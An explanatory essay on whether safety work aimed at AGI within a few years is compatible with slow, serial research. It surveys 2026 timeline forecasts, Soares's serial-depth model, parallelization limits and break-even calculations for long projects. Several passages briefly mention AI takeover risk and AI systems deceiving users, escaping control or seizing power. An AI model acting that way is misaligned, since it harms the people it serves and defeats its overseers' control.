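# Whether preparing for a short AGI timeline is compatible with slow, cumulative safety research

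## Short timelines, slow research and three ways they might conflict

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Some of this work can help within months, as when a team tests a new model, finds a dangerous ability and tells the developer. Other work takes many years because each result builds on earlier ones, or because it requires founding an institution and training its staff. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the world in 2027 or 2028, others in the late 2030s or later. If the early dates are right, a ten-year research programme that begins now will finish too late. But people who spend the next few years only on emergency measures will miss out on knowledge they had time to build if the late dates are right.

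Two pieces of advice from 2026 point in opposite directions. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 13 November, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) urged safety workers to choose plans that produce results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic expects AI to automate much of AI research during 2027. If the leading company does not solve how to control its systems while that happens, Jurkovic thinks that in many cases only a sharp slowdown or a pause within the year would avoid catastrophe. Jurkovic also thinks most people doing nontechnical safety work are following plans too slow for this timeline and should probably switch, chiefly to persuading companies or legislators to slow down.

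Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, had argued the other way in March, writing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that work needing five years or more is probably underrated. His examples of work that can bring large benefits, but only after some years, include founding a research field, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research and completing a PhD. He concedes that shorter projects would beat most of these over a three-year window. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord rejected blanket advice to work only on what produces results within a year or two.

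Jurkovic wants some people to stay on technical safety research, and Ord thinks governments and academics should prepare far more for an early arrival of AGI, so neither holds an extreme position. They disagree partly about dates, but some disagreement would remain even if they agreed on those, because a forecast alone does not determine how a person, or several thousand people, should divide their effort.

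### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans should produce their benefits before AI reaches it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the looser everyday term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI much better than humans at almost everything.

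A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that Ord's examples differ a good deal from one another, and that people will argue for years about whether AI could take over. The objection is fair, and it matters most for short plans. If the threshold is vague by a year or two, that makes little difference to someone choosing whether to start a ten-year programme, but it can determine whether an eighteen-month project finishes in time.

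A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. In conversation people reduce it to one year, which loses a lot of information. Ord shows this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Ord reproduced in March 2026, the most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

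Short timelines here mean that AGI arrives within about three years, medium timelines three to ten years, and long timelines more than ten. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that, before ChatGPT, "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which many people now call long.

The payoff delay of a piece of work is the time between starting it and its first useful effect on risk. Jurkovic wants delays of under a year, while Ord estimates about five years for a book. Research is cumulative when each result makes later results possible or easier, whether the results come quickly or slowly.

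Three kinds of work recur in the debate. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Governance covers the laws, treaties, company rules and public bodies that constrain how people build and use AI. It is also an example of slow work that succeeded. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Capability monitoring means measuring what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, so that people can adjust their plans. For instance, the evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them.

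### What forecasters expect, and of what

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They include the development of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Forecasts of different events can be years apart without contradicting one another.

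The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses two milestones of its own. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the other milestone, can automate all white-collar work. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, spoke of superintelligence in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the most prominent sceptic of very early dates, gave a forecast for full automation in a conversation with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

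| Forecaster | Event | Median or probability | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI | Likely during 2027 | 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Superintelligence, on the same condition | Median perhaps early 2028 | 13 November 2026, Jurkovic |
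| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, on the same condition | About 1 in 3 within a year | 16 November 2026, Patel |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026, Mowshowitz |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026, Patel |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | March 2026, Forethought; median repeated in July, Wiblin |

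These rows concern different events, so they shouldn't be averaged. The AI Futures Project could be right about 2027 and Ord about 2038 if a long gap separates AI that can do AI research from AI that changes the world. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord gives a reason to expect some gap. He compares a system that became superintelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks the experience that senior jobs need. Gaining that experience might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. But this is a better argument for slow economic change than for a late deadline, because an AI might be able to seize power long before it could run a large company well.

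The forecasts also differ in their conditions. Most of the November forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Ord's has no such condition, so its later median may partly reflect the chance that somebody does. Ord's figures are also several months older than the others and predate METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which led several of the other forecasters to revise their forecasts. Even so, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, and told Wiblin that arrival within nine months was unlikely but impossible to rule out.

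Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. This is an estimate of harm, which need not change when the expected arrival date of AGI does. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are the most directly comparable, because both answered the same question on the same day, in conversation with each other. Asked whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. By Patel's account, the two did not consider this a huge gap, but it is large for planning. A project that delivers at the end of 2028 would most likely be in time by Erdil's estimate but more likely than not too late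 by Kokotajlo's.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the likelihood of what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the stock of computer chips stays fixed, as does, roughly, the supply of real-world data, but AI systems find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which produces better systems that find further efficiencies. If this loop runs long enough before it fizzles out, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo answers that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly. Both are extrapolating from the loop's early stages, since nobody has yet seen it run to its end.

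The AI Futures Project's own extrapolations give dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher that are close together. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, once fitted to its reading of METR's estimate, gives February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from one company, some of it self-reported. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace of progress.

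### How the forecasts have moved

The same group had moved its dates in both directions during the preceding year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mainly because the group had improved its modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. Two months later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The next two updates brought forward the dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead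 (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved the medians to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Less than three months before the November jump, even the group's most aggressive distribution had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one the group now inferred from METR's estimate.

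In December 2024, Jurkovic's post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put the median for AGI three years away. In a February 2026 note, Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029 because AI had affected the real world less than predicted. According to a later note on the same post, the median was back to around the end of 2027 by 17 November. A researcher who trusted the February forecast could have begun a three-year project with time to spare, but by November the median was more than a year before that project's end.

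In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one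 in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

This record is a good reason to distrust comfortably late dates, and it weakens any case for long timelines that rests on AI's supposed inability to do original mathematics. It is less relevant to Erdil's case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still hold long timelines if they doubt that the benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, and names Erdil as an example. Todd's scoring lends this some support, since most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

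### A project, a person and a field

Whether preparing for an early arrival of AGI is compatible with slow, cumulative research depends on who or what has to do both. The narrowest version of the question is whether a single project can reduce risk within a year or so and also leave behind something that later work can build on. Some projects plainly do. Each of the AI Futures Project's updates was useful on the day it appeared and drew on the group's earlier model, METR's lengthening series of measurements and a scenario that the group could grade against events. A PhD or a book, by contrast, delivers most of its value at the end. Under Mowshowitz's demanding test, a plan is bad if it assumes that the crucial events come after 2027, or if it assumes that they come in 2027 and has no fallback. Few items on Ord's list of long-term work would pass that test alone, but two projects run side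 by side might pass it together.

For an individual, some choices exclude others. Somebody working their way up a government department cannot spend the same year lobbying an AI company full time, and a doctoral student who leaves for urgent work may find it hard to return if AGI forecasts move later again. Jurkovic's advice is for people in this position. How much they lose by choosing one kind of work depends on how much of their skill and reputation carries over to the other, and on whether they can do the two in turn.

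In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argues for specialisation. If different people bet on different dates, the field can prepare for several even though no one person can. The mistake, in his view, is to treat one date as certain while everyone else makes the same bet. Compatibility then depends on how the field divides its effort, and Ord and Jurkovic also disagree about the current division. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival and may even have begun to bet on it. Jurkovic thinks that most of those in nontechnical work have no plan likely to produce results within a year. Both could be right, since a project meant to produce results in 2029 might look like short-timeline work to Ord but is too late for Jurkovic. Neither of them counts people or money, and Ord admits that the full portfolio of work is hard to know.

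## What makes some safety research slow

Whether a project due in 2029 could finish sooner depends on why it takes so long. Two more engineers might save a year on a project that is short of engineers, but they would not help one that is waiting for an idea, a publisher or a new generation of students. "Slow, cumulative research" covers all of these cases, and some conflict with an early deadline much more than others.

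### Four kinds of slowness

Research is serial when each step depends on earlier ones, so adding people does not shorten it much. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled in independently, so several people would finish sooner than one. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, and the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Extra solvers would speed up a pile of easy puzzles but not one hard puzzle, even if both took the same total work. In AI safety, the usual example of serial research is agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what an agent is and what it means for one to have a goal. Researchers have to define a concept before they can prove theorems about it, and prove those theorems before they can base a training method on them.

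Cumulative research doesn't always have to be done one step at a time. METR's task-length measurements are cumulative, because each new model adds a point to the trend. But each measurement is useful as soon as METR publishes it, and other groups could measure other models in the same week. More staff could speed up everything except the wait for new models, since a five-year trend requires five years of them.

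A long delay before work has an effect may have little to do with research. Ord's five years for a book include winning a contract, waiting for the publisher, and then waiting a year or more for readers to act on it, so adding a second author would not halve the time.

Growth compounds when the people a project trains or recruits go on to train and recruit others. A training programme can teach many students at once, unlike a proof, which has to be worked out in sequence. It still needs time, because this year's students have to become competent before they can teach anyone.

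| Work | Steps must follow in order | Builds on earlier results | Long payoff delay | Growth compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only if it attracts students |
| Measuring AI capabilities | No | Yes | No | No |
| A book for general readers | Partly | Not necessarily | About five years | Only if readers join the field |
| Training new researchers | For each student | Partly | A year or more | Yes |

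Only the delay before research pays off conflicts directly with an early deadline. Whether the steps must be done in order matters because it determines whether money and staff can shorten that delay. A short deadline is a problem for cumulative work only when the early results are useless by themselves, but it is always a problem for work whose benefits compound, since most of the benefit comes at the end.

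### When an hour of work is worth most

In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project about how the value of work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) depends on when people do it. One effect, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what shape it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

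The other effects favour starting early. Course setting means finding that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, which are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Growth includes investing money and building a movement. Serial depth is Ord's term for the constraint that some work has to be done in sequence, as when each storey of a skyscraper must be in place before builders can start the next.

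Ord thought these effects could be very large. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value. An early hour of movement building could yield a hundred extra hours of work later. Ord concluded that the next decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most direct research on particular risks coming afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing or keeps a movement's supporters interested, but he valued such research chiefly for those side effects.

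Of all the factors, Ord was least certain about serial depth. It is a reason not to leave all the research to the final year, but he could not say how many years ahead the work has to begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh that against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years off. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Several of his conclusions change if that risk is five years off.

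The case for postponing direct research is much weaker if the deadline is five years away. Ord gives no yearly rate, but if the tenfold penalty builds up evenly over 30 years, it comes to about 8% a year. Research done five years early would then keep about 68% of its value, compared with 10% for research done 30 years early. A hundredfold return on movement building over 30 years corresponds to about 17% a year, which over five years turns one hour into a little more than two. On these figures, an early hour of movement building is worth a thousand early hours of direct research when the deadline is 30 years away, but only about three when it is five years away. If recruits need two years of training before they are useful, even that advantage may largely disappear. Ord expected financial investments to double in two or three decades, so in five years they would grow by only 12–19%.

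The assumption of an even rate makes early research look better in one respect. Part of Ord's penalty on early work comes from better tools arriving later, and if AI tools improve fastest just before the deadline, much of this year's research may be easy to repeat in two years. A researcher with a five-year horizon therefore still has some reason to wait, though waiting is riskier than it was in 2014.

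The case for course setting holds up better on a short timeline. A year spent going the wrong way wastes a fifth of a five-year period but only a thirtieth of a 30-year one, so a correction is more valuable, provided that working it out takes months and not years. The value of self-improvement depends on how long it takes. A four-year degree would leave only one year to use it, whereas a two-month course is still worthwhile. Serial depth, the factor Ord trusted least, matters much more. If the work that must be done in sequence takes two years, a field with 30 years can put it off for 28, but a field with five can wait only three. If it takes six years, the field with five is already too late to finish it at the normal speed.

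Ord's advice to build first was reasonable in 2014, and compounding work has since had twelve years to pay off. A curator on the Effective Altruism Forum later revived the essay and asked whether the movement should have put more into money, influence, expertise and community. One respondent said the movement still lacked enough talent and power for the biggest problems, and that people had several times drained resources from projects that were growing well. Ord's reasoning still holds, but the same advice would be poor today for someone with Jurkovic's timeline.

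### Soares's thousand person-years

Nate Soares thinks serial depth is much greater than a couple of years. In 2022, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work on alignment, he explained why serial depth matters with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares considers it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The remaining 100 person-years fall into four chunks that can proceed side by side, but each takes 25 years and nobody can complete it sooner.

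Forty people could finish all the work in 25 years, with four on the serial chunks and 36 on the rest. Adding more people, even ten thousand, would not finish it any sooner.

In computing, this limit is known as Amdahl's law. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job but the rest has to run in sequence, the job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N). As N grows, this factor approaches but never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). In Soares's model, a lone researcher would need 1,000 years and an unlimited workforce would need 25, so the work can be sped up at most 40 times. In practice, large teams do worse than the formula suggests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside Brooks's law from software engineering, which states that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden much faster than it increases the workforce.

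If AGI is 26 years away, the four serial chunks finish with a year to spare. If a research project then brings AGI forward by two years but also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, only 24 years remain for serial chunks that need 25, and alignment fails. Soares directed this argument at AI researchers who claimed that their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. In the model, their work uses up scarce calendar time in exchange for parallel progress, which was already plentiful.

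If AGI is three years away, the same numbers imply that nobody finishes a serial chunk, or even one of the five-year pieces, however many people the field hires. Each serial chunk would be 12% done. Losing two more years would make no difference, because the work was going to fail anyway. The model therefore gives the strongest reason to protect calendar time when the deadline falls just after the serial work would be done, and no reason when the deadline falls far short. Someone who accepts Soares's numbers and expects AGI in three years can hope to gain decades by slowing AI development, or can leave partial results for AI systems to continue. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the second option as a reason to keep working on theory.

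The cut-off is sudden because Soares assumed, for simplicity, that an unfinished chunk is worth nothing. If half a theory of goals would make an AI system somewhat safer, each lost year would do some damage, but none would be decisive. The figures are also invented, as they have to be in a toy model, and Soares said that the real research landscape was more complicated. But he called 25 years fairly fast for the kind of progress he had in mind, which might require a new generation of researchers.

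Soares bases his reason on the history of mathematics and physics. In his reading, technical fields often build on slightly wrong concepts. Students grow up with the resulting methods, and a few become skilled enough to see the problem clearly while still young enough to try a new approach. If alignment has to go through this cycle three times, five years will not be enough, however large and well funded the field becomes. Soares adds that even if the world's best minds turned to alignment once they had a dangerous system to study, this would supply many more researcher-years but only a handful of calendar years.

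Even Soares doesn't think all alignment work is serial. His rule of thumb is that work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. It is more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. Most current alignment research falls between the two.

### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

Soares also argued that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people doesn't let them finish in about a quarter of the time. He saw that each new person with enough vision to lead a line of work set off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early thinkers, had research programmes that did not help each other, and later arrivals such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy started their own. Assistants and good support might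 double the speed of one such leader. Soares had tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, and had failed.

He did not think anyone was making a mistake. The space of possible approaches is huge, and most people can make progress only where they have an intuition to guide them, so a new person's intuition usually leads somewhere new. But this is worrying because if every approach needed 30 years of study to succeed, starting a hundred today would bring the first success no sooner than starting one.

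That conclusion depends on every approach taking the same fixed time. One reader pointed out that if success comes at random, with an average wait of 30 years for each project, the expected wait for the first success among n independent projects is 30/n years. Ten projects would then wait three years on average, the same as if the researchers' efforts had combined perfectly. This model is too optimistic, because it gives each project some chance of solving alignment on its first day. A second reader had once simulated cases where a few attempts do far better than the rest, and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But this reader agreed with Soares that every attempt may need some minimum time. Suppose that each project needs ten years plus a random further period averaging 20. The expected wait would be 12 years with ten projects and just over ten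 with a hundred. Under these assumptions, trying many approaches is very useful if AGI is 15 years away, but no number of them would produce a success within five years.

Soares accepts part of this, since he says that real paths differ in length and that extra people shorten the expected time at least a little. Failed approaches also help later researchers, who can read why they failed and start closer to the answer. Work that doesn't stack may therefore still be cumulative.

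Researchers may fail to build on each other's work partly out of habit, which could change. Academics usually have to build on existing work to publish, whereas the online forums where much early alignment theory appeared gave more credit for original frameworks. Another commenter, who had worked in universities and in industry, estimated that two competent researchers with a shared interest have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of working productively together on a new problem, and thought research groups undervalued good managers. If that estimate is right, ten failed pairings are very weak evidence that alignment is unusually hard to divide among researchers.

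The historical evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Soares cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that required someone to withdraw for several years. A reader replied that collaboration with mathematicians had greatly helped both men. Another thought that new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and knew of none that had been successfully sped up.

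### Theory, engineering and good-enough methods

Soares's examples come mainly from theory, which critics regard as unusually serial. They say engineering is different, and that wars show how fast it can go when governments assign enough people to it. This may overstate the case, since people tend to remember the crash programmes that succeeded. One sceptic listed some that failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation computing project and the X-33 spaceplane, which took a great deal of effort and never flew. Defenders of Soares's view replied that wartime engineers usually knew what they were trying to build, whereas alignment researchers do not yet agree on what a solution would look like. Once somebody has worked that out, a large workforce could test, refine and apply it in parallel.

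Both sides can therefore agree that engineering work can be done in parallel. They differ over whether alignment has become an engineering problem, and the answer partly depends on what people want from alignment. A theory that covers any possible mind, however capable, probably needs long chains of conceptual work. Keeping next year's models from deceiving their users or escaping control might need only methods that work well enough without anyone fully understanding why. Researchers find such methods mostly by trying things on existing systems, so a field can develop many at once and each can be useful immediately.

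A craft is enough only if it improves at least as fast as the systems it has to control. One young researcher who otherwise found Soares persuasive compared this to reaching escape velocity: methods good enough for today's AI would let people use that AI safely to develop methods for the next generation before anyone built it. This works if progress is gradual, or if developers agree not to build systems they cannot yet align. It is much less promising if the software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about happens. Soares also expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend to new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. The case for a good-enough craft therefore depends less on how research works than on how suddenly AGI arrives.

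Researchers also struggle to know in advance which steps are serial. A hard Sudoku looks much like an easy one until someone tries to solve it. Researchers can't see the whole structure of the alignment problem, so they can't simply start the longest chain of steps first and plan the other work around it. One critic of Soares observed that the knowledge needed to allocate researchers well may come from the parallel work. Early interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, is a plausible example. Finding any good way to interpret the networks may have been a serial problem, but the people studying many models in parallel were best placed to discover which parts of it were hard.

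This is nearsightedness again, and it weakens the case for any plan that sacrifices everything else to one supposedly essential chain of theory. Seriality still matters, though. If nobody knows which of several lines of work will take 20 years, a few people can start each one with few resources, and they will learn more in the first year or two about which work depends on which.

### Whether more work could happen in parallel

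Soares treats the length of a serial chunk as fixed, while Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, treats such limits as something that technology can change. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the observation that a firm that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same things twice, whereas a research field gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and then combine the results.

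Trammell calls whatever lets researchers and equipment work in parallel "parallelization technology". Effective research is limited either by this technology or by the supply of researchers and equipment, whichever is scarcer. In one of Trammell's examples, the goal is to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at once, which would raise the limit on effective research but not remove it.

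In Soares's model, then, 25 years may be how long a chunk takes with today's tools rather than a fixed minimum. Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research, and both have counterparts in safety work. One is that experiments have serial depth, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computing power allows more experiments at once, but only improvements such as faster chips shorten each experiment. A safety team that wants to know how a model's goals change over a long training run has to wait for the run to finish. The other bottleneck is coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them, which is largely what Soares found alignment researchers failing to do.

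AI systems could make coordination much easier, because new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares's visionaries have roughly the opposite problem, since they have plenty of different ideas but cannot combine them.

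In early experiments with small groups of AI agents, the gains from adding agents tended to level off, but making agents start afresh raised the limit. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that running four agents in parallel, instead of one, helped on three of four tasks. The exception was a task that involved research on a small language model. On one programming task, the average best score rose by 21%, but the parallel agents improved their score by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but did not prevent the plateau, and 30 further proposals from each agent added only 1.4%. Making agents discard their accumulated working sessions and start afresh worked better. Even on the one task where ordinary parallel agents kept improving, the agents that started afresh finished 15% ahead of them.

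This resembles Soares's idea that fields need newcomers who have not absorbed the old way of seeing a problem. If fresh starts are what matter, AI systems can make them far more often than universities can produce a new generation. But the tasks all had scores that the agents could use to tell whether they were improving, and alignment theory has nothing similar. Four agents are also too few to show what happens with thousands. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how much they benefit from better coordination tools. Such a test would also have to separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of any problem to get harder as the easier improvements run out.

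Human judgement may remain the slow step in research where nobody can check the answer automatically. Liang models a project as a series of decisions, some of them novel, meaning that an AI agent cannot predict what the human wants. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total human effort still grew in proportion to the size of the project. Liang acknowledges that this follows largely from the assumptions, and an agent that learned while it worked could break the pattern. Liang also claims that AI does not speed up exploration at the frontier. This looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, but mathematicians can check a proof, and Liang expects the greatest difficulty in research that is both new and hard to verify. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*,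 reached a similar view of alignment in March. Africa argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution, while people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and judge whether those questions capture the original worry. Africa thought this unlikely to change within 18 months.

The same limits apply to the research that makes AI more capable. Trammell focuses on the loop in which AI systems improve their successors, and he distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of effective research grows, the loop can be as explosive as the usual models predict. If the technology improves more slowly than that, but still faster than AI itself, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.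 Trammell does not know which outcome to expect, and says hardly anyone has studied the question.

A low limit on parallel work would therefore delay both safety research and AGI. The worst case for safety is that companies can reach AGI mainly by scaling up existing methods and running many experiments at once, while alignment still requires new concepts that must be developed one after another. Soares's argument depends on something like this asymmetry, because more parallel research can do harm by bringing AGI forward only if a lack of such research was holding AGI back.

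## How the chance of early arrival lowers the value of a long project

If nobody can shorten a five-year project, much of its value depends on whether transformative AI arrives before it is finished. Nobody knows when that will be, but a rough probability is enough to work out how much better a slow project must be than a fast one to be worth choosing. On some forecasts the slow project has to be only slightly better, and on others many times better.

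### Ord's case for broad timelines

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first premise is that well-informed people disagree, and have kept disagreeing even as they all revised their forecasts in response to evidence. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that hardly anybody with a forecast outside it understands the question better, but Ord thinks a peer does about half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence well.

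Ord's second premise is that individual forecasters are very uncertain. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord finds that their three distributions overlap a good deal, despite the very different medians, and he thinks blending them would give a reader a reasonable forecast. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined forecasts whose 80% intervals ran from years to centuries.

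Ord concludes that plans should account for the whole range of dates. As of March, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that relied on arrival then would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ord also warns against waiting for certainty, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

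The first premise still held at the end of November. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described two views. One expects AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation without yet replacing everything people do. The other is that superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He called anyone with more than medium confidence about where things are going "totally crazy".

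A broad distribution can still put most of its probability on the next two years. If forecasters as a group have been too slow, as Todd found for the past 18 months, blending their older forecasts preserves the error. Ord's argument rules out planning for one date, but how much a long project loses still depends on the actual probabilities.

### The break-even multiple

The simplest calculation multiplies a project's value if it is in time by the chance of its being in time. If V is that value, d is the payoff delay in years, and S(d) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after d years, then:

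expected value = V × S(d)

Ord applies this to a book. With a five-year delay and a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Even if he doubled his estimate to 2 in 5, a book would keep 60% of its value.

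Fast projects can also be too late, so a fair comparison needs both probabilities. The break-even multiple is how many times better the slow project has to be, if both succeed in time, for the two to have equal expected value:

break-even multiple = S(delay of the fast project) / S(delay of the slow project)

Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within about three years. If that risk is spread evenly, a one-year project keeps about 97% of its value. A book keeps 80%, so it needs to be only about 1.2 times as good as a one-year project to match its expected value (0.97 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2).

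The result is very different with a median like Jurkovic's, which was perhaps early 2028, about 15 months after the post appeared. If the risk of arrival is the same every year, the chance of finishing in time halves every 15 months, which gives S(d) = 0.5^(d/1.25). A one-year project keeps 57% of its value, while a five-year project goes through four halvings and keeps about 6%, so the multiple is about 9.

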